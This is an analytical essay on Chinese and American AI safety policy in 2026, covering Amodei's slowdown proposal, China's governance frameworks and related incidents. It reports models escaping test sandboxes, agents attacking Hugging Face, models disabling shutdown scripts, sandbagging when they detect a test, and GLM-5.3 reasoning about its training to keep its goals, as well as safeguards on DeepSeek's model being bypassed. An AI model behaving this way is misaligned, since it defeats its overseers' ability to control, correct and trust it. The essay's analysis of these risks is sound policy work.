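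Moonshot deliberately gave up some performance, which AI companies seldom advertise. But the filter only reduced K3.1 Pro's gain over K3 from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth, and the new model is still far better at hacking than the one that had worried Frontier. If hacking ability comes mostly from general progress in programming and reasoning, as Anthropic said of Mythos, removing training material on hacking will leave most of that ability in place.

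So much may also have remained because the new model inherited it from K3. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the new model as K3 with further training. If so, the filter could keep attack material out of the later training but could not remove what K3 had already learned.

The method still makes sense for an open-weight model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can filter requests, watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, as Anthropic did with the spies who used Claude. Moonshot can do none of this once someone has downloaded K3.1 Pro. It can train the model to refuse, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Knowledge the model never acquired is harder to add, because an attacker has to find suitable material and train the model on it. That would probably be too difficult for an angry teenager, though a determined group could do it.

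All of this concerns cases where a person asks for an attack, but nobody asked K3 to leave the sandbox in Frontier's test. K3 found and used an easier way to reach its goal, which took only the ordinary skills of a programming agent. A model that can't write an attack can still look up an answer it was supposed to work out, or delete an inbox, as Summer Yue's agent did. K3 is the best evidence for this, since it got out despite scoring only 33% on the hacking test.

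The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that if Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers, those answers would have included little advanced hacking, because Anthropic blocks such requests. K3 would then have got round Frontier's sandbox after training that accidentally included little attack material. This depends on Kratsios's accusation being true, and China calls it groundless.

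Weaker hacking skills limit what an agent can do after it escapes. OpenAI's agents needed previously unknown software flaws to leave their sandbox, and a less skilled model might have given up. But to make an agent follow its instructions, developers need the kind of training, containment and monitoring that OpenAI promised after the Hugging Face attack. K3.1 Pro's filtered training is a remedy for misuse, and it addresses the British and American institutes' July finding better than it addresses Frontier's.

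### Who tests Chinese models for severe risks

Maier called Moonshot's account of the filter unusually frank for a product launch. He also pointed out that outsiders could not check the company's figures until it published the weights, which it promised to do by 4 November.

The most developed Chinese scheme for severe AI risks comes from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, rather than from a company that sells models. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025) covers seven dangers: hacking, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, AI research that escapes human control, deception and scheming, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. For each danger, a yellow line serves as an early warning and a red line marks a risk that nobody should accept. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone, where its developer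 can release it normally and keep monitoring it. Between the lines, the developer should add protections and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

Scott Singer noted in early 2025 that the Chinese companies' safety pledge lacked red lines like those in the Seoul Commitments. The Shanghai laboratory set red lines within months, and four of the seven dangers it lists involve AI systems acting against or outside human control. Chinese institutions can evidently set capability thresholds when they choose to.

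Hacking is an example of how a threshold would work in practice. The laboratory considers where a model runs, who or what might cause harm, and which ability would make the harm possible. K3 can run on anyone's computer with an internet connection, the likely source of harm is a human attacker, and the ability is carrying out an attack from start to finish. In 2025, no model the laboratory tested had crossed the yellow line for hacking. A year later, K3 completed a simulated network attack in one attempt out of ten, though nobody was defending the network. The laboratory should consider whether this result puts K3 over the line. If it did, Moonshot would have to control who could use K3, which would be possible only before it published the weights. An open-weight developer therefore needs to test for the yellow line earlier than a company that can withdraw its model, but the framework does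 not require Moonshot to test for it at all.

The laboratory reported that no model crossed a red line. Most models were in the yellow zone for manipulation, and some reasoning models were in it for self-replication or deception. The laboratory could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

It is harder to establish what Chinese companies do privately. The South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek tests its models for self-replication and hacking, but DeepSeek has not published the results. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, that calls the behaviour of agents "untrustworthy". Outsiders can, however, see how well DeepSeek's safeguards work. Pelrine, in *Security Stress Test*, reports that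 attackers with little skill got past those of DeepSeek-V4-Pro 98 to 100% of the time, on subjects that included chemical and biological weapons. A published method for defeating the previous model's safeguards still worked on V4-Pro without changes.

Another foreign finding about loss of control in a Chinese model came from Apollo Research, which published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* in October 2026, about a model from Zhipu. A model that understands how rewards shape it can choose its answers during training partly to influence what later versions will be like. Apollo found that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned this way without being prompted to. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but Apollo is concerned that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to keep them.

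GLM-5.3's reasoning about its training is closer to Bostrom's argument than anything K3 did. Bostrom expected a capable system to resist having its goals changed, and GLM-5.3 has shown some of the reasoning that such resistance would require. Apollo saw this only occasionally, and reasoning about the effects of training is far from defeating it. Still, the finding is evidence against the idea, raised by Huawei's rotating chairman Eric Xu, that Chinese AI may be too far behind to face such risks.

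The leading American companies publish much more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish their capability thresholds and release long reports with their major models that give test results for hacking, biological weapons and signs of misalignment. They have also disclosed failures that no customer had seen. QbitAI reported that after OpenAI's announcement in July, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its past cybersecurity tests and found cases in which its models had reached real systems.

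These publications are limited because the companies decide what to test and what to leave out. Reports written for a model's release also don't cover models a company keeps for its own use, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Straits Times, Chinese standards allow developers to commission outside safety assessments and anticipate that outsiders will test and audit open models. But China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic has advocated.

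Open weights partly make up for the missing disclosure. Frontier could test K3 without Moonshot's permission and publish whatever it found, which no outsider can do with an unreleased American model. But the weights don't record what happened while Moonshot was training and testing the model. METR and Redwood could explain the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI let them read what its agents had written. If K3 escaped from one of Moonshot's own sandboxes, outsiders would learn of it only if Moonshot told them or the victim noticed.

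## The September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

By September 2026 the summer's escapes had persuaded many of the people who build *frontier* models, the most capable ones, that AI development should slow down. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, signed an open letter asking the US government for rules to slow it, according to a New York Times report that Cowhig excerpts. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also argued for slowing down, but combined this with measures to keep China behind, so Chinese critics could object to his fears about AI, his plans for China, or both.

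### Three researchers speak out

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduced the post about a week later, when it had 172 million views.

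Coxon added that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two of Anthropic's research leaders backed him, according to the Axios article *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising very capable models, said that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

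Only Hubinger gave a probability, and it covers the next ten years. Axios shortened that period when it summarised all three warnings as being about "this decade". VandeHei and Allen admitted that outsiders cannot check such vague warnings, and said that nobody was describing an imminent threat. They took the warnings seriously because the people giving them see models before the public does, and because dozens of other insiders had sounded increasingly frightened for months. These are good reasons to listen, but warnings from colleagues who work together and share the same worries are not independent evidence.

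Washington was divided from the start. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that members of Congress called for new rules, while the Pentagon rejected the extinction warning.

### The argument for a slower pace

Amodei published his essay on 12 September. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that he saw little sense in a pause when people proposed one in 2023, and that two recent developments changed his mind. One is that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. The other is the attack on Hugging Face. His argument has four premises:

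1. AI is speeding up its own development, and this could outrun people's ability to understand and control it.
2. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were badly misaligned, and more capable agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.
3. Researchers can use extra time to make models safer.
4. Companies can slow down together without giving up their commercial position or America's lead.

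The first premise is easier to defend than Good's claim about an intelligence explosion. Amodei needs to show only that AI's abilities are growing faster than safety research, which could happen without an explosion. His evidence is mainly what Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have written about their own work.

Amodei also worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gives no calculation for this. His worry assumes that later agents will be about as misaligned as those in July. The British AI Security Institute's study of cheating gives this assumption some support, because more capable models did not clearly cheat less. But misalignment also depends on training, which OpenAI has changed since the attack.

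The third premise is why he thinks 2026 is different from 2023. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them for signs of danger was like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But his objection to the 2023 proposal could apply again if the models of 2028 fail in ways that no current model does. Studying current models for longer would then help less than he hopes.

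None of these premises requires superintelligence, but Amodei still reads the Hugging Face attack as Sheehan would expect an American to. He acknowledges that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he judges the attack by what stronger agents might do later.

### From evaluators to an agreement with China

Amodei proposes three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access its employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to this step at once and asked governments to require it of other frontier companies.

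Evaluators inside AI companies would also see models that are never released, which would fill the gap Helen Toner found after the Hugging Face attack. Such evaluators at OpenAI might have connected the early warning signs. But OpenAI's own staff saw those signs and let the tests continue, so evaluators would also need someone to act on their findings. Dave Karpf, who has long analyzed technology executives' manifestos, makes a similar objection in his newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), pointing out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

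In the second step, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei says some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is an obvious obstacle, since it restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

Both steps include regulation, which Amodei gave more prominence in a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the sequel's five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. Amodei argues in the sequel that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts more than argues that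 AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", with some way to verify that they comply. China matters most here, and Amodei accepts that controlling the pace of frontier AI development worldwide would require its cooperation. *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (Carr, 2026) describes the eventual aim as agreements with China on testing, dangerous uses and the pace of development.

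Before any such agreement, however, Amodei wants to hold China back. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that his essay asks Washington to stop the sale of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China, and to act against smugglers and China's remote use of data centres in other countries. The essay also calls for action against distillation, which the White House had already accused Moonshot of using. Amodei believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

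### Support from rivals and a "hoax" in Washington

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call to slow down. Altman wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness" and asked the government to help with international coordination.

President Trump rejected the call. He first blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China "because whoever wins AI wins". On 14 September he called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX", according to *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and said that "the only one that is happy about it is China". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen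 Huang, agreed that alarm about AI was excessive. Nvidia sells chips for AI, so tighter export controls and slower development could both reduce its sales.

Other Republicans rejected a halt without calling the risk a hoax. House Speaker Mike Johnson said America would lose its competitive edge over China under a moratorium, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they build, but also stressed staying ahead of China. Neither fully addressed Amodei's position, since he had written that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

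Karpf (2026), a critic of the industry, agrees with Amodei in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but does not trust the companies to restrain themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In his newsletter, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to "stop open source" and concentrate power in Anthropic.

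Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, but Karpf thinks the rules might suit Anthropic as the company in front. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would protect the leader's position. It would do less for OpenAI, which Karpf says Anthropic was beating, so Altman's support is some evidence that the worry is sincere. All three companies might still gain if the rules burdened smaller firms and developers of open-weight models more heavily. Commercial interest can explain part of the proposal's timing and design, but the Hugging Face attack happened regardless of Amodei's motives.

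Some critics argued that Anthropic's plan would help China, the opposite of the charge that soon came from Beijing. Leavy (2026) titled his article in the online magazine UnHerd *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

### What Chinese officials and newspapers objected to

The first Chinese coverage was quite neutral. On 10 September, two days after the researchers' posts and before Amodei's essay, the state news site Guangming Online carried a Global Times report headlined, in Cowhig's translation, "U.S. Researcher Issues 'Doomsday Warning'". The report repeated Axios' account that AI out of human control could destroy humanity within the decade, along with the qualification that the researchers saw no imminent high-level threat. Cowhig's excerpt contains no mockery and no mention of rivalry with America.

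Four days later, Global Times also ran an editorial attacking Amodei's essay. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for curbing China's development and keeping China out of global AI governance, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). Editorials are more opinionated than news items, but the tone probably changed mainly because the essay asked Washington to keep China behind, which the warning had not done. The editorial did not dismiss the danger either, arguing that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control in global AI development".

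China's foreign ministry replied the same day. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and "vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and called for open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). It is unclear whether he meant fear of AI or fear of China. In The Straits Times, Catherine Thorbecke linked the remark to Silicon Valley's talk of AI destroying humanity. But Xinhua's report mentions both the call for a slowdown and Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would endanger American security. Alongside "confrontation" and "vicious competition", "fear-mongering" fits fear of China at least as well as fear of AI. Unlike Trump that day, Guo did not call the risks imaginary.

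Global Times also interviewed three Chinese specialists for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiang Ligang, who comments on telecoms and technology policy, saw a contradiction in the essay between seeking China's cooperation and trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University argued that Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who used to work with Amodei, said that a company whose technology will supposedly decide the fate of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value and makes it harder for others to enter the industry.

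Karpf and Palihapitiya made largely the same objections, and Global Times quoted American sceptics at length to support them. The newspaper wrote that The Atlantic "raised similar questions" about Amodei's motives, but the sentences it quoted from the magazine describe what other people say about him.

Liu also warned that people should take the long-term risks seriously. A second Global Times article, Chen's (2026) *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, treats AI's dangers as real and shared, and argues that naming a winner would not make them disappear. These comments show that a Chinese state newspaper could attack the plan without denying the danger, though none of them endorses the American warnings or discusses whether Hubinger's 10% or Amodei's botnet is realistic.

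Some Chinese researchers and companies have another reason to take Amodei's first concern seriously: they hope to build the self-improving AI he fears. Thompson notes that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own self-improvement without human help. Martin Chorzempa told him that some Chinese AI companies talk on earnings calls about trying to unleash recursive self-improvement.

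### Who would stay ahead

The Chinese suspicion follows from how a slowdown would affect the American lead. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and slow to three-quarters of their normal speed for a year. They will make nine months' worth of progress. If Chinese companies continue at full speed, they will make twelve, and the American lead will shrink to three months. America keeps its six-month lead only if China slows down as much as it does, and widens it only if China slows down more.

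Amodei wants to slow the frontier and also to widen America's lead. If both happened at the same time, Chinese companies would have to slow down more than American ones because they lacked chips, whether or not their government had agreed to anything. Amodei says this openly, though Global Times described it as the essay's hidden agenda. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), drawing on Guardian reporting, quotes his goal of keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible".

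There is a safety argument for the chip controls. Thompson often hears that America cannot slow down because China won't. A wider American lead would weaken that excuse, since American companies could then spend a few months on safety without being overtaken. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries refused to slow down, a problem the chip controls partly address.

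This argument works only if America uses its lead to slow down, and Trump had just said it would not. Congress or the White House could adopt the measures against China and ignore the rest of the essay. Beijing would then face tighter controls while American companies kept developing AI as fast as before. A Chinese official could therefore believe everything Amodei says about rogue agents and still oppose his plan.

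The charge that safety was a pretext is less convincing. Amodei committed Anthropic to letting evaluators inside, and his staff's fears had nothing to do with containing China. But in April, three months before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had also presented Mythos as a reason for the United States and its allies to stay ahead. Amodei's wish for an American lead doesn't depend on that summer's incidents, and the essay would have provoked less hostility in China if he had argued for the slowdown and the American lead separately.

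Global Times extended the accusation to Amodei's American opponents. In Qi (2026), *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Chinese experts say that both camps want to contain China and preserve American dominance. The experts are partly right, since Amodei, Bessent and Johnson all want America to stay ahead. But the disagreement is real, because only Amodei would accept limits on American companies to reduce the danger.

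### Whether China's rules already cover these risks

Madeline Carr gave a better answer to Amodei than the charge of hypocrisy in The Conversation on 29 September. She saw a "China-shaped hole" in the story that the United States and its allies first create a system of governance and China joins last. China already has AI rules, assessments, compulsory filings, technical standards and government oversight, and it has extended them as the technology changed.

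Carr is right that China has regulated AI more than the United States has. China has had a register of algorithms since 2022, and Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told the Guardian that Beijing had turned its attention this year from the content AI produces to the actions it takes. Chinese regulators also have the authority that Karpf says Amodei's evaluators lack.

However, the rules only partly cover the risks in Amodei's essay. The binding rules mainly cover services people use, such as recommendation systems, chatbots and digital companions. The Hugging Face attack came from agents in internal testing, which even China's May guidelines for agents hardly cover. The guidelines call for research on groups of agents, which is close to Amodei's worry about swarms, but that call would not have stopped a swarm.

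Amodei's other main concern is how quickly AI improves AI. Framework 3.0, which the CAC issued two days after his essay, addresses recursive self-improvement but is not binding. Gabriel Wagner, who studies Chinese AI policy, told the Guardian that Amodei and the Chinese government have "more common ground than people might assume". They may agree about the risk, but they still differ on speed. China's latest Five-Year Plan relies on AI for development, and local governments offer AI businesses money and cheaper rent.

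China might act faster in an emergency. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia argued that Beijing's central control over infrastructure and business could help it respond to an AI disaster. But Wang thought neither government was ready for a genuine loss of control. Strong government powers help only if officials learn of the problem in time. In July, OpenAI did not know for a week that its agents had broken into another company.

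### Two refusals on the same day

On 14 September Trump called the danger a hoax, while China's foreign ministry condemned fear-mongering. Both governments rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown. Trump also rejected his warning, whereas Chinese officials and state media objected mainly to a slowdown that would leave China behind. Su said that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause on American companies' terms, because it regards AI as central to its sovereignty and has spent years catching up.

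These reactions fit Sheehan's account badly, because the American president dismissed the prospect that is supposedly central to American thinking, while a Chinese state newspaper warned about loss of control. Trump, like Bessent, does treat AI as a technology that will decide which country wins, but someone can believe that without expecting AI to escape human control.

Americans who oppose a slowdown can also cite China's refusal, and Chinese officials can cite Trump's. But Amodei was speaking for a company, and his plan began by restricting China's access to chips and offered Beijing a place only in the last step. Beijing's answer is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a proposal from Washington that slowed both countries equally.

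## Loss of control in Chinese official documents, 2024 to 2026

On 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, the country's National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), a standards committee, released *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). The framework says that AI has begun to speed up its own development, and that people should watch whether it will outrun their ability to foresee and control it. This warning is much like the first premise of Amodei's essay, and it was published while China's foreign ministry was condemning fear-mongering.

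TC260 had issued version 1.0 in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, both under the direction of the CAC. Comparing three versions of one document shows official thinking better than comparing speeches given on different occasions. But specialists draft the framework, and Sheehan's claim was about China's political leaders.

### The first two versions

*AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), from SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that TC260 published the framework to put China's Global AI Governance Initiative into practice. The framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. According to The Straits Times, this was the first time such a framework in China explicitly described a loss-of-control scenario.

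Each step in the scenario makes the next one easier. A system that can get its own computers can run copies of itself on them, so switching off one copy doesn't stop the rest. Bostrom's argument is much the same, except that it doesn't require self-awareness.

Version 2.0 added a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence that comes before the system gathers resources and copies itself. This is a looser idea than Good's intelligence explosion, in which each improvement makes the next come faster. A leap would be a serious problem for a country that regulates AI one use at a time. If AI improves slowly, officials can write a rule for each new kind of failure as it appears, but a leap could bring several dangerous abilities at once.

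The drafters also added a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". An expert commentary later published on the CAC's website said the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival and development, and mentioned a scenario of "AI breaking loose". The CAC's own statement, in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, referred more blandly to a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" environment for AI development.

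*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) identifies growing concern in version 2.0 about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. It describes the document as a statement of what technical experts and policy advisers in China think. *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (Lin, 2025) also lists "leading enterprises" among those who helped to draft version 2.0.

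Both versions came out before OpenClaw existed. The 2024 version described machines seeking power when there was hardly any evidence of it outside laboratories. This seems at odds with Sheehan's view that China's leaders weigh each new piece of evidence without a conclusion in mind. The scenario probably came from the international debate among researchers, which Chinese scientists had joined by 2023.

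### What the 2026 version describes

The preface to version 3.0 says that AI has moved from "answering questions" to "carrying out tasks". Hacking has become more automated as a result, and failures in computer networks can spread to the physical world. On the longer term, the preface says that AI already shows a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models learn and optimise on their own and improve themselves recursively. It calls for "attention and vigilance" over whether the speed and direction of this progress will exceed human foresight and control.

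This passage describes recursive self-improvement in the present tense, in a document issued under the direction of China's main AI regulator. Its wording is less certain than Good's and closer to Amodei's. Amodei's essay appeared two days earlier, too late to have had much influence on a document of this length, though he and the drafters may well have read the same reports from AI companies.

The first chapter on risks contains a box about "unexpected autonomous behaviour". It gives three examples, which the drafters attribute to industry reports:

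- Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and changed or disabled the shutdown script so that they could go on with their task.
- Some models noticed that they were being tested, then deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done to get a more favourable result.
- Models trying to raise their test scores used flaws in the test environment to break out of it and enter real outside systems.

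The box names no company or country. The first example closely matches a test that Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported in 2025, in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged the script meant to switch it off. The third is almost certainly the attack on Hugging Face.

The drafters say such behaviour makes a model harder to control and interrupt, and makes its safety test results harder to trust. Unreliable test results could undermine many other rules. Suppose a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that solves more than half of a set of hacking tasks. A model that recognises the test could solve only a third of the tasks on purpose, avoiding the safeguards while keeping all its abilities.

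Loss of control also appears in the fifth of the framework's five principles, which calls the loss of control (*shikong*) of agents' behaviour a "prominent" risk. The framework also uses *shikong* for a single machine that goes wrong in a warehouse or on a production line and disrupts the machines around it. Elsewhere it calls for prompt action on risks to "human survival and development". The number of times *shikong* appears is therefore a poor measure of concern about extinction.

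The document also calls on people to "actively study" shared norms for dealing with AI's catastrophic risks. This is a commitment to do research, and it takes up one clause in a long sentence about governance.

### Innovation as the first priority

The same sentence makes promoting innovation "the first priority" of AI governance and preventing risk its "starting point and end goal". This wording lets officials avoid choosing between the two. The first principle leans towards innovation, since under it regulators should be tolerant of new AI and use "sandboxes". Here a sandbox is a legal arrangement that lets companies try out new products under supervision, with some room for mistakes. It is unrelated to the closed computer environments that the OpenAI agents and Kimi K3 escaped from.

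In comments to China Central Television, Wen Yuheng, who studies AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, proposed combining innovation and safety by making safety measures stricter as an innovation proves riskier and looser when the risk is low. Without safety, he said, innovation "could become a potentially destructive force", according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

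In the fuller Chinese text of the interview, 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer asked Wen about American calls to slow AI down and about claims that China's lead in AI would endanger American security. Wen called this view one-sided and said China's technology and American national security were not necessarily connected, but he did not say whether a slowdown would make anyone safer.

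Most of the risks listed in the framework have little to do with loss of control. They include models that make things up, biased algorithms, training data that leads to illegal output, leaks of personal information and badly labelled data. Under supply chains, the framework accuses "individual countries" of using export controls to cut others off from chips and software. A chapter on the inherent *anquan* risks of AI can therefore include both American trade policy and a model that resists shutdown. Chen Yixin's essay, published the day before, made a similar complaint about export controls.

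The drafters are more balanced about open models than Global Times was in July. They say that the makers of closed models design the safeguards alone, that outsiders can hardly audit them, and that these safeguards judge context poorly. Hugging Face had run into the last problem when American models refused to examine its attack log. But the drafters also say that people can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. These risks apply to Kimi K3 and several other leading Chinese models, so the drafters were not simply defending their own country's products.

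Version 3.0 is not mandatory, so a company that ignores its advice on shutdown breaks no rule. Wen compared it to a ruler that regulators can measure companies against, and said that companies following it would also win users' trust. It may have more influence than its legal status suggests, because Chinese companies depend on the goodwill of the regulator that directed the work. Chinese regulators already make companies test their chatbots for political content before release, so they would know how to require tests for dangerous behaviour too.

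The official announcement, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), covers new trends, new challenges and keeping AI safe and controllable, but doesn't mention recursive self-improvement or catastrophic risk. If the drafters had included warnings about these in the framework mainly to impress foreigners, the announcement would probably have drawn attention to them.

### Grading a risk, and the appendix on agents

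Version 2.0 was the first to include principles for grading risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In version 3.0, the factors to consider are where and how widely people use the AI, and how intelligent it is. Regulators and companies are then supposed to choose measures that suit the grade.

Summer Yue's email agent is a simple example. It worked in one person's inbox, where the likely harm was lost or leaked mail, and it could plan and act by itself, but not very reliably. A regulator would probably give it a low grade. If a bank put the same agent in charge of payments for ten million customers, the grade should rise sharply because the setting would be more sensitive and the scale far larger.

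OpenAI's research model is harder to grade. It had no customers and ran only in tests, so it would seem harmless in setting and scale. Its only high score would be for intelligence, yet it caused the most serious incident of the summer. The model would receive strict controls if one high score is enough for a high grade, but it might not if the grader averages the three scores.

Still, version 3.0 goes further than the May guidelines for agents by including intelligence, and it also has a chapter of safety advice for model developers.

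The appendix on agents is the longest of the three in version 3.0, at nine pages in Chinese, and is a framework for managing their risks. The main text sorts these risks into four groups:

- **Identity and permissions.** Someone steals an agent's credentials, or its owner gives it more access than it needs.
- **Reasoning and planning.** The agent misunderstands what the user wants, drifts away from the task or has its goal hijacked.
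- **Tools.** An attacker tampers with a plug-in or with the data it returns.
- **Memory.** The agent stores something it shouldn't, or what it remembers becomes distorted, corrupted or stolen.

Yue's agent fits the last group, because it lost her instruction to ask before acting.

A separate item covers attacks that nobody ordered, in which an agent pursuing a legitimate task may break the rules, form an intention to attack and carry out the attack by itself. According to the item, this could in serious cases cause widespread cyber incidents without warning. The scenario is close to Amodei's worry about a swarm of agents taking over the internet, though the item gives no date or estimate of the damage.

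Wen told Chinese television that agents had caused a "structural" change in governance. In the internet age, he said, people mostly carried their real-world behaviour into virtual space, but now agents' actions in virtual space affect the real world. He described version 3.0 as a response to agents and did not mention machines competing with people for control.

### The emergency plan, the newspaper and Xi

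Before any of the incidents, China's 2025 national emergency plan already listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The listing is weak evidence that officials expect AI to kill people on a similar scale, because *anquan*, the word translated here as "security", is broad. An official could prepare for "AI security incidents" while thinking of a failed hospital system or widespread deepfakes. The listing still matters in practice because Chinese emergency law covers prevention and early detection as well as rescue, which gives officials a reason to monitor AI before something goes wrong.

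On 9 January 2026, People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper, published an interview about superintelligence in its opinion pages, titled *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (roughly, "Why the world is paying attention to super AI"). The commentator Peng Fei interviewed Zeng Yi, and began by contrasting how enthusiastically people talk about AGI with how they talk about superintelligence. Zeng had signed the 2023 extinction statement, so the editors presumably knew his views. In July he told a Beijing forum that people must never forget their "responsibility" to control AI, Guancha reported. The interview shows that the subject was acceptable to the Party's main newspaper, though it does not commit the Party to Zeng's views.

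On 17 July 2026, President Xi told the World AI Conference that people must prevent the misuse of AI and "ensure that artificial intelligence always remains under human control", in ChinaTalk's translation. He also asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had already called for the last three in 2025.

Version 3.0 takes much of this directly from the speech. Its fifth principle repeats Xi's list of systems and his line about human control almost word for word. The preface includes a promise to look for the right answers to his four "questions of the times", the first of which is how people should get along with machines that have begun to think. The preface's opening also shares a long run of phrases with Xinhua's commentary on the speech. China's top leader therefore backs human control, but the committee's repetition of his words is not independent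 evidence that its experts share the concern. The passages on recursive self-improvement and deceptive models are better evidence that they do.

Xi's sentence also does not specify how AI could leave human control. An AI system could resist its operators, or a company could let software make decisions no one checks. In August Sun Xiaobo, the senior foreign ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader AI legislation. A law would have to specify who must keep control and how.

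### The Qiushi article on an intelligence explosion

On 16 November 2026 Qiushi, the Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

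His judgement carries weight because he is also the main proponent of the view that China's leaders do not start from AGI. Officials read Qiushi to learn the Party's positions, and its editors are unlikely to print a claim about human survival that the leadership finds absurd. But the article may be the journal's own view and may not signal a change of policy, and it does not call for slowing down. It appeared three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen, so the editors may have timed it with that meeting in mind.

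The English translation is also open to dispute. The Chinese term is *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), where *zhineng* means intelligence and *baofa* means to erupt or break out, as a volcano or an epidemic does. Chinese writers more often translate Good's "intelligence explosion" as *zhineng baozha* (智能爆炸), using the ordinary word for a bomb exploding. Some Chinese readers therefore understand the Qiushi phrase as a looser "intelligence burst".

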